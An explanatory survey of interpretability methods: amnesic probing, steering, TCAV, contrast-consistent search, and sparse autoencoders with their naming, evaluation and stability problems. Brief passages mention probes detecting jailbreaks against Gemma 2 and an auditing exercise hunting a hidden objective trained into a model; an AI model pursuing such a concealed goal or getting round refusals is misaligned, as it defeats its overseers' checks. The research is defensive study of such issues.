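One can test whether a network uses a concept by removing the concept from the activations and seeing what the network can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues turned this into a standard procedure in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They fit a linear probe, project the activations to remove the probe's directions, fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Then they run the rest of the network on the edited activations.

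The repetition matters because a network can store the same thing more than once. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the activation is (y, y), where y is the concept, and the probe reads only the first number. Ablating that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second number. The network's performance collapses if it reads the first number and is unchanged if it reads the second, but the concept is still in the activation either way.

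The same thing happened in trained networks. Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether a string of zeros and ones has had an odd or even number of ones so far. After he ablated the probe's direction, a new probe was almost exactly as accurate as the original in every case he checked. On the odd-or-even task and one other, the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy after this ablation, so they appeared not to use the concept. But when he removed directions repeatedly, the models lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases. They lost at most 4% when he removed the same number of random directions.

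Elazar and colleagues applied their method to BERT, a language model from 2018 whose activations have 768 numbers. BERT is given the word at each position and has to output the same word, which it does correctly 94% of the time. The table shows its accuracy after they removed various grammatical properties from the last layer, and after they removed the same number of random directions instead.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT without the property | BERT without random directions |
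|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

The damage from removing a property has to be compared with the damage from removing random directions. Removing grammatical relations does severe damage, but it deletes 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random does nearly as much. The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is much stronger. Without them, it began to replace small grammatical words with unrelated ones, such as "rotate" for "and". For phrase starts, the probe was right 85% of the time, well above the 59% it could get by always giving the more common label, but removing the property did no harm. Across the properties, probe accuracy was not reliably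 related to the damage from removal.

BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since the test only covers what happens after the last one. The result also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, so that BERT had to guess it from context, removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

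Removing a property from a network's representations can also remove other information. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the missing label back and retrained its output stage. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97%, so the missing label could account for the damage. For grammatical relations, it reached only 74%, which suggests that the removal had also deleted other information BERT needs. The check can miss some unrelated damage because retraining can make up for it.

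Removal can also be incomplete. The method deletes only what a linear probe can detect, and a network might use a concept in some other form. In one of Jiang's small models, no linear probe could find the odd-or-even count after the removal, but the model still solved the task. In his larger models, the removal often reached its limit of 256 directions before the concept was gone, so the damage he measured there is probably an underestimate.

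A probe can work best at one layer while the concept matters most at another. In Pythia-160M, a small language model that Jiang trained further to track how deeply brackets are nested, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but ablating its direction did the most damage at layer 7, where performance fell by 30 points. This was the single-direction ablation, so it shows where the network is fragile, not where it needs the concept. Even so, a researcher who tested only layer 11 would have missed the effect.

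### Adding or exchanging a concept

Removing a concept tests whether the network can perform a task without it, while steering and swapping test whether changing the concept is enough to change the output in a particular way. Steering and swapping often give more convincing evidence, because almost any damage to the network lowers accuracy, but accidental changes rarely produce the specific answer a researcher predicted.

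*Legible Failures* (2026) gave language models passages that link several entities to obligations and asked which belongs to which, with six possible answers. The models often got this wrong although a probe on their activations got it right. When the probe and the model disagreed, the researchers pushed the activation towards the probe's answer, without knowing whether it was correct. Accuracy rose in all eight models. The models evidently can use the information that the probe reads, though they had not been using it properly in the cases they got wrong.

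A large push can have effects that never occur in normal operation. Suppose a concept's score lies between 0 and 6 on all real inputs, and a later part of the network outputs the score minus 10, or zero if that is negative. The output is zero on all real inputs, so the concept has no effect on it. A researcher who steers by adding 15 will see the output rise to between 5 and 11 and may conclude that the network uses the concept. It is safer to start with small pushes, to check how far the new activations lie from ordinary ones, and to compare the effects with those of equally large pushes in random directions.

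Keeping the score in its normal range is not enough, as Makelov and colleagues showed in work that Jiang describes. Suppose the activation is (c, d), where c carries the concept but no later layer uses it, and d controls the output but is zero on every real input. The direction halfway between the two is v = (0.71, 0.71). An input with the concept has the activation (1, 0) and scores 0.71 along v, while an input without it has the activation (0, 0) and scores 0. If we move the second activation along v until it also scores 0.71, it becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the output changes because d is no longer zero. A probe along v would detect the concept, and the swap would change the behaviour, even though the network never uses c, and d never carries the concept.

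A researcher can detect this by splitting the direction into parts and testing each one separately. In this example, changing c has no effect, and d does not vary with the concept in real data. In a real network, however, the researcher does not know in advance which parts to split the direction into.

### Testing with tiny changes

Another way to avoid unnatural activations is to consider the effect of an extremely small change. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that does this, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To test how much an image network relies on stripes when it recognises zebras, one collects pictures of striped things, perhaps as few as 30, and some random pictures. One then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets' activations at a chosen layer. The concept vector v is the direction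 perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1.

Let f(x) be the activation for a zebra photo x, and h the function that the remaining layers compute from it to score the class "zebra". The sensitivity of that score to stripes is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))]/ε = ∇h(f(x))·v.

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the zebra score rises with each number in the activation. If v is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient for one photo is (2, −1), then S = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so a little more stripiness raises the zebra score. For a photo with the gradient (0.5, −1), S = −0.2, so stripiness lowers it. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S is positive, so it is 0.8 if S is positive for eight photos in ten. Kim and colleagues found that two widely used image networks rely on stripes for zebras, on red for fire engines, and on Siberian huskies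 for dogsleds, even though huskies are hardly a defining feature of a dogsled.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a concept vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector about 500 times against different random pictures and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This guards against noise, but the vector can still pick up things that merely correlate with the concept. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the training pictures included suits.

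The TCAV score counts only the sign of each derivative, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photo gets the maximum score of 1. A derivative also describes only the immediate neighbourhood of an activation. If a network already gives "zebra" a probability near 1, a little more stripiness may change nothing, even though removing the stripes would change the answer. TCAV and removal can therefore give different results that are both correct.

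### Probing without labels

All of these methods need labels, which people cannot always supply. We may not know which answers to a hard question are true, or we may want to find out what a model represents as true even where that differs from what we believe. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) replaced the labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

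Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts from yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, for instance "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activation for both versions. Then it subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions, because otherwise the easiest thing to find would be which word comes last. A linear probe turns each activation into a probability that the statement is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises

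[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over the questions. The first term asks the two probabilities to add up to 1. By itself it would be satisfied by a probe that always answers 0.5, so the second term asks for one of the two to be near zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This did not mislead most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS therefore seemed to offer a way to recover a model's knowledge regardless of its output. But its loss is the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so it does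 not determine which is which. Burns and colleagues picked whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss is not specific to truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter "q", there is a probe that outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the rest. Its two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so its loss is zero. The proof shows only that such a probe exists as a mathematical function. A linear probe on real activations may be unable to compute that function, or training may find a different probe.

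Farquhar and colleagues then showed that the problem occurs in practice. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS's accuracy on whether the reviews were positive fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more natural version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. Two standard methods for finding the main pattern in data behaved much the same without any rule about negation, so that rule seems to have contributed little to CCS's original success.

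This is a strong objection to reading the result as the model's knowledge, but a better method may be possible, and researchers have looked for one. Before searching, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar pairs of activations and subtracts the averages within each group, to remove prominent patterns such as Alice's opinion. Another method searches for logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested it on an invented taste in poetry, where the better poem is always the one that mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing, as expected, because nothing in the model connects the sun with the quality of a poem.

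In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of these methods under less favourable conditions. When they asked whether politicians' statements were accurate, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples had the same answer, as they would in a search for rare malicious code, and when some questions had no objective answer. Training a probe on easy questions with known answers and then applying it to hard ones was not reliable either. Combining the two approaches sometimes helped, but it was not reliable.

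These methods find whatever distinction is most prominent, which is less of a drawback when the goal is to find implicit concepts rather than truth. A prominent distinction that nobody asked about could be what one wants to discover. But the methods return only a direction, and someone still has to work out what it represents. Farquhar and colleagues could recognise "Banana" and "Shed" because they had added those words to the inputs themselves.

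### Concepts that nobody has labelled

A probe trained on labels can find only a concept that a researcher has already thought of and knows how to label. In the Othello network, for example, somebody had to think of "mine" and "yours" before a linear probe could find them. Tests of whether the network uses a concept have the same limit, since amnesic probing and TCAV both rely on labelled examples to define the concept they remove or measure. CCS doesn't use labels, but someone still has to choose the questions.

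Negative probing results are especially hard to interpret. If no probe finds a concept in a network, the network may lack it, may store it in a form the probe cannot read, or may represent a slightly different concept instead. Where labels exist, probes are hard to improve on. On Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, adding probes built on sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions without labels, brought no overall gain over using ordinary probes alone. The better argument for such dictionaries is that they might contain concepts that nobody has thought to label.

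## Sparse autoencoders and the search for unlabelled concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites each activation of another network as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary from the activations alone, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a dictionary that can describe every activation with only a few directions may have recovered the network's concepts.

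### Learning a dictionary

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer list f, with one number for each entry in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(Wx + b).

Here W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry is an SAE feature, and its number in f is its strength on this input. After training, nearly all the strengths are zero on any given input, so the list is called a sparse code. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

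x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c,

where c is another list of constants and x̂ is the reconstruction of x.

Suppose a toy network's activations have two numbers and represent three concepts: Spanish along (1, 0), food along (0.6, 0.8) and computer code along (−0.8, −0.6). A Spanish recipe has the activation (4.2, 1.6). With all constants at zero, let the encoder's weights be (1, −0.75) for Spanish, (0, 1.25) for food and (−0.8, −0.6) for code. The three scores are 3, 2 and −4.32, and ReLU sets the last to zero. The decoder computes 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 1.6), which is the original activation. The encoder's weights for Spanish differ from the Spanish direction because they subtract what food contributes to the first number. Unlike a difference of means computed from Spanish recipes, the dictionary separates the language from the topic.

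Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

over a large number of activations. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes strengths towards zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes. Without it, a dictionary with more entries than the activation has numbers could reconstruct everything perfectly from meaningless directions. With λ = 0.1, the Spanish recipe costs 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Lowering the Spanish strength from 3 to 2.95 would add 0.0025 to the squared error but save 0.005 in penalty, so the L1 penalty also makes an SAE understate how strongly each concept is present.

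Two common variants avoid this. A top-K SAE has no penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths. With K = 2 it would reconstruct the recipe perfectly, but with K = 1 it would keep only Spanish and output (3, 0), with a squared error of 4. A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold and penalises the number of active features rather than their strengths, so some inputs can have more active features than others. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used JumpReLU for a set of SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

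Real dictionaries are far larger. One of the SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues used on Gemma-2-9B has about 131,000 features, of which 114 are active on a typical token. The reconstruction is never exact. To measure the effect of this error, He and colleagues replaced the original activations with the reconstructions and tested how much worse the model became at predicting text. Allowing more active features generally reduced the damage, but it also makes each activation's description longer and harder to read.

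The concepts an SAE recovers also depend on the SAE itself. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that each type of SAE favours concepts arranged in a particular way, so different types recover different concepts from the same network. SAEs of the same type can also recover different concepts in different training runs.

### How features get their names

Training produces directions and strengths but no names, and there are too many features for people to name by hand. Peng and colleagues describe how researchers use a language model to name them. The researchers run a large body of text through the network and collect some passages on which a feature is strongly active and some on which it is not. A language model reads both sets and proposes a concept that the passages in the first set share. To score the name, the researchers have a language model mark whether other texts contain the concept,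 then check how well these marks agree with the feature's actual strengths. One feature named "Byzantine Empire" is active on passages about that empire in English, French and Spanish.

Some automatic feature names are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic name was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Other names fit the examples but are too broad. A feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, and it was not active on the French phrase at all.

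The second kind of failure is hard to notice because the usual procedure starts from texts that activate the feature, so it doesn't find the relevant texts that fail to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common this failure is. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, had it write ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many of these activated the feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, points out that a score for a one-sentence name doesn't separate the quality of the name from that of the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu's method avoids this problem because it doesn't use names, so a bad name can't cause a miss.

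Among 1,347 features whose names had scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new passages were fair tests, annotators compared some that had failed to activate a feature with the original examples. They rated 79% "indistinguishable", against 83% for passages that did activate the feature. One reason a feature can stay off when a passage fits its name is absorption. If a dictionary has features for both "maths" and "algebra", training can reduce the number of active features by leaving the "maths" feature off whenever the "algebra" feature is on.

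About 6% of these well-named features miss at least half of what they should detect. The true share of unreliable features could be much higher, because Tian and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with a million, and only 2,061 passed their filters. The rest were active too rarely to supply enough examples, or stopped being active when the passages were shortened. Larger dictionaries also had lower average sensitivity, which is a problem because the obvious way to find more concepts is to train a larger dictionary.

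A feature's name may correctly describe the texts that activate it without describing its effect on the network. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared each feature's direction with the directions the model uses to score its next token. In two Gemma-2 models, only 24% and 26% of features passed the test of pointing to a coherent group of words, such as "frozen", "ice" and "refrigerator". These shares depend on the thresholds the researchers chose, and a feature can have other effects, such as directing which earlier words the next layer attends to. In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off a feature that passed changed the score of the associated word more than switching off a comparable feature that failed. The name therefore describes an effect at least for the features that passed, but for the others, a name drawn from activating texts describes only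 when the feature is active.

### Tests against simpler methods

No one has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers cannot check an SAE's dictionary against one. They have instead asked whether SAEs do useful tasks better than simpler methods.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help probes most when the data are poor. A probe on raw activations can easily fit noise because it has thousands of inputs, and a probe on a few meaningful features should be less prone to this. For each of their 113 tasks, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of other methods improved results on test data when the method that did best on validation data was chosen.

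With plenty of balanced data, this researcher would choose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks and end up slightly worse off on average. The team then cut the training data to as few as two examples, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the data, and flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful gain in any of these settings. They also did worse than ordinary probes on most of eight tasks in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

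Kantamneni and colleagues found that the apparent advantage of SAE probes in an earlier, more favourable result from Anthropic came largely from a weak baseline. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes beat the ordinary ones in 2.2% of tasks. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, while the ordinary probes still used only one token. Once the team gave the ordinary probes a way to combine tokens too, the figure fell to 8.7%.

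*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models. The concepts came from the automatically generated names of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. A language model wrote 72 training texts containing each concept, and the test texts included difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the researchers pushed the model towards a concept while it followed an unrelated instruction. A second language model gave each answer separate ratings from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets zero on one of them gets zero overall.

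| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The last two rows are the most informative. Choosing the feature using labelled texts, instead of by its name, closed most of the gap in detection. The dictionary often contained a feature for the concept under another name, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor names explain at least part of the result. However, better detection did not lead to better steering, and even the difference of means steered poorly compared with asking the model to mention the concept.

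Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better steering from SAEs. They matched features to the tags that users put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", kept the 50 best matches in each forum and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. In several forums, this worked about as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that needs less compute, though not as well as prompting. This shows that some features have the effects their labels suggest. But the researchers tested only the features that best matched a tag, and they also discarded those that seemed unlikely to steer well, so an SAE user who needs one particular concept may not find a feature that steers it.

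The third negative result came from Google DeepMind, which had built the SAEs in both of these evaluations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reported in a LessWrong post that they had trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2. They trained the probes on one set of requests and jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusal) and tested them on other requests and new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on the new data. The team had predicted that a probe restricted to a few SAE features would generalise better, but the best single feature did worse, and probes on several features, which had been nearly perfect on the original data, lost more of their accuracy. Further training the SAEs on chat conversations improved the results, but not enough to match the linear probe.

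The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority. They called this result disheartening but not enough on its own to justify the change, and also cited similar failures elsewhere, the many known flaws of SAEs and the shortage of convincing successes. They still saw some use in SAEs, because the features had helped them quickly notice that their harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as brackets at the end, which a probe could have exploited. They suspected they could have found this without an SAE, given more time.

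### Known and unknown concepts

In all these tests, the researcher starts with a concept and tries to detect or produce it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are the wrong tool for this. Simple methods are good at acting on a concept the researcher can already specify, but they cannot produce a list of candidates when the researcher does not know what to look for. On this view, the negative results are correct but provide little evidence about whether SAEs help with discovery.

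The paper also explains why SAEs should be expected to do worse when the concept is known. A probe on SAE features can use only the information the encoder kept, which can't be more than the original activation contained. Prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train models to follow instructions. The argument about lost information is weaker when a probe has very few examples, because discarding information can then help, as long as what remains is relevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped to see this benefit, so its absence when data was scarce is some evidence against the dictionaries themselves.

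The main evidence for discovery comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). Its method, HypotheSAEs, starts with a set of texts and an outcome, such as news headlines and how many people clicked on them. It trains an SAE on the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent whole texts. It then fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the SAE's features, with an L1 penalty so that only a few features are used. Finally, a language model names the selected features, and each name becomes a hypothesis. One hypothesis is that headlines that mention surprise or shock get more clicks, and another is that headlines that ask the reader a question get fewer.

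A feature can predict clicks well while its name does not, so Movva and colleagues proved a bound on the loss. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a property. Then

S(name) ≥ S(feature) − δ,

where δ measures how badly the name fits. To compute δ, take the share of texts with the named concept on which the feature is active, and the share of texts activating the feature that contain the concept. Subtract the smaller share from 1, and divide by the fraction of texts without the concept or without the feature, whichever is smaller. Suppose a feature raises the average outcome by 0.2, the smaller share is 90%, and about 95% of texts lack the concept. Then δ is about 0.11, and the named concept must make a difference of at least 0.09. If the smaller share is only 80%, δ is about 0.21 and the bound guarantees nothing. The name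 has to be quite accurate before a good feature ensures a good hypothesis.

On headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. The method was also more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, when used to compare the answers of different AI models, SAEs also found larger differences than language models did, at between an eighth and a half of the cost. For example, xAI's Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous requests more often than nine other leading models.

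According to Peng and colleagues, discovery also tolerates faulty features better than detection does. Once a feature has led researchers to suspect that surprise attracts clicks, they can label the headlines for surprise directly and test the idea without the SAE. This argument works for false leads but not for omissions. Researchers won't test a hypothesis if the dictionary has no feature that points to it, and a feature that misses half of its concept's occurrences may predict too weakly to be selected.

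A hypothesis may also pass the test because of a confounding factor. One feature in the dictionary for Congress concerns North Dakota, and mentions of the state could predict a speaker's party merely because of who represents it. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can account for such factors when they select features. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) describes the spread of these methods into economics and social science, and combines hypothesis generation with statistical tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses.

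A further limit for studying implicit concepts is that HypotheSAEs doesn't show that any network uses the concepts it finds. The embeddings come from one model and the clicks from human readers, so the method finds concepts in the texts that predict what readers do. Replacing the clicks with a model's own decisions, such as a reward model's scores, would come closer to testing whether that model uses the concepts, but the result would still be a correlation until someone changed a concept and found that the decisions changed as well.

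Peng and colleagues cite work at Anthropic that took this step, using a close relative of SAEs. The model wrote a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active before the second line began, which suggested that the model had picked the rhyme in advance, and interventions on its activations confirmed this. The method found this feature without a probe for "rabbit", which few people would have thought to train at the end of a line about a carrot.

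### What the failed probes show

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs to edit classifiers, disputed what Google DeepMind's experiment had tested. In an exchange under the post, Marks argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, a probe on a few of its features might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. The experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that may be false however good the SAE is. For example, "harmful intent" might be a blend of hundreds of more specific concepts, such as poisons, fraud and threats, which is too many for a probe limited to five features, though an ordinary probe can weigh them all.

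A co-author of the post replied that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs. If a linear probe finds a useful direction and no small set of SAE features works nearly as well, then either the model has no single concept of harmful intent or the SAE failed to learn it. The experiment doesn't show which. Marks is therefore right that poor probe performance doesn't by itself show that the dictionary is poor. But the "living room" feature that ignores French and the unreliable features that Tian and colleagues found are direct evidence that SAEs often fail to represent a concept cleanly.

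Another commenter's suggestion matters more for implicit concepts. The SAE may have learned a concept that the model uses and that agrees with the benchmark's "harmful intent" in nearly all cases. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels would then score higher because it learns the definition used for scoring, but the model's own concept would better predict its behaviour. The commenter proposed testing SAEs on how well they predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of how well they match human labels.

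The two sides were closer on discovery than the dispute suggests. The authors agreed that SAEs remain promising for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but considered this a weaker claim than the original hope of a complete and precise list of a model's concepts. One of them compared SAEs to clustering, a standard way of grouping data, and doubted that SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's activations. Marks mentioned a supporting case, an exercise in which teams searched for a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. There, searching the training data by meaning proved a good alternative to SAEs. The results from HypotheSAEs suggest the opposite, so whether SAEs do better probably depends on the task.

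Marks also described a use that does not fall clearly on either side of Peng and colleagues' distinction, in which researchers know which concept worries them but have no data that isolate it. For example, a classifier might be trained to predict people's occupations from short biographies in which gender and occupation always coincide. A probe trained on these biographies cannot separate the two. But a person could read the names of the classifier's SAE features and switch off those about gender, without any labelled examples of gender. This depends heavily on the names being right. Marks and colleagues had done it successfully, although deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too.

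### Unknown to the researcher, or without a name

Peng and colleagues count a concept as unknown if the researcher cannot say beforehand which concept will answer the question. The concept itself may be familiar. For example, people already knew what surprise was, but not that it predicts clicks. All the successes above are of this kind, including the rhyme with "rabbit" and Grok-4's habit of clarifying requests.

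The usual procedure is poorly suited to finding concepts for which people have no word. An SAE could contain a feature for such a concept, since its training involves no words. But the language model that names the features has to describe each one in a short phrase, and if no phrase fits, the feature gets a low score. The score doesn't distinguish it from a feature that responds to an incoherent mixture of things, so researchers who keep only well-named features will discard both.

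## Whether there is one right set of concepts to recover

An SAE feature that nobody can name might be an unfamiliar concept or an accident of training. To tell which, researchers need to know whether one set of concepts fits the activations best or several fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions together allow only one value for it.

### The same activations in two sets of directions

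Suppose each activation in a toy network is a pair of numbers, and the network represents Spanish along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and food along (0.6, 0.8). Dictionary A consists of these two directions, and dictionary B consists of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table shows three activations written in terms of each dictionary.

| Text | Activation | Strengths in A | Strengths in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish news | (4, 3) | 5 and 0 | 4 and 3 |
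| English recipe | (3, 4) | 0 and 5 | 3 and 4 |
| Spanish recipe | (7, 7) | 5 and 5 | 7 and 7 |

Dictionaries A and B both reproduce every activation exactly. More texts of the same kinds would not help to choose between them, since both can exactly describe any mixture of Spanish and food. But only A's features correspond to those two concepts, while both of B's features are active on every text.

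Sparsity favors A, which needs four active features over the three texts, while B needs six. A's strengths add up to 20 and B's to 28, so an SAE with two features and an L1 penalty would learn A. This choice depends on the assumption that few concepts are present at a time. If the network's later layers used the first number for one purpose and the second for another, B would describe the computation better, but the SAE would still learn A.

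The sparsity setting also affects which dictionary an SAE learns. Training a top-K SAE with K = 2 favors neither dictionary, because neither uses more than two features on any text. With K = 1 and room for a third feature, the SAE would learn a separate direction for Spanish recipes, (0.71, 0.71), because a single feature would have to reproduce the whole activation.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

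In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that only one efficient dictionary fits a model's activations if three conditions hold. First, each activation must be an exact sum of at most K directions from a dictionary that has more directions than the activation has dimensions. Second, the directions must be distinct enough that no combination of up to 2K of them comes close to cancelling out. Third, every set of K directions must occur together in some inputs, with strengths that vary freely. Any other dictionary with the same size and K then contains the same directions in a different order. No alternative dictionary can represent every input with fewer than K directions, and a smaller dictionary needs at least 2K directions for some inputs.

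Real text violates the third condition because some concepts never occur without others. All jazz is music, for example. Let music have the direction (1, 0) and jazz (0.6, 0.8). A text with music at strength 1 and jazz at strength 2 has the activation (2.2, 1.6). This is also 2.2 of music plus 1.6 of a different jazz direction, (0, 1), and every text about music can be rewritten this way. The two dictionaries have the same number of features, and their features are active on exactly the same texts. But an intervention that switches off the jazz feature leaves (1, 0) with the first dictionary and (2.2, 0) with the second. The data therefore don't determine which direction represents jazz, even though they determine which texts involve it.

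### Different runs, different features

The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so comparing two SAEs requires matching their features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average similarity between partners. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases.

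Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42% of their features. They were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

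Some of these unshared features look good. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the second SAE responded instead to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

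An unshared feature might be missing from the second SAE, or the second SAE might describe the same part of the activation with other directions. To find out which, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only the decoder's directions, which is a looser test. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. Switching off the stable features damaged the network's predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The larger number of unstable features roughly made up for their being active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

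The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered nearly the same region of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. This doesn't prove that all unstable features in real models arise this way.

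Stability also depends on the type of SAE. The table shows results for GPT-2 at similar levels of sparsity. Variance explained is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
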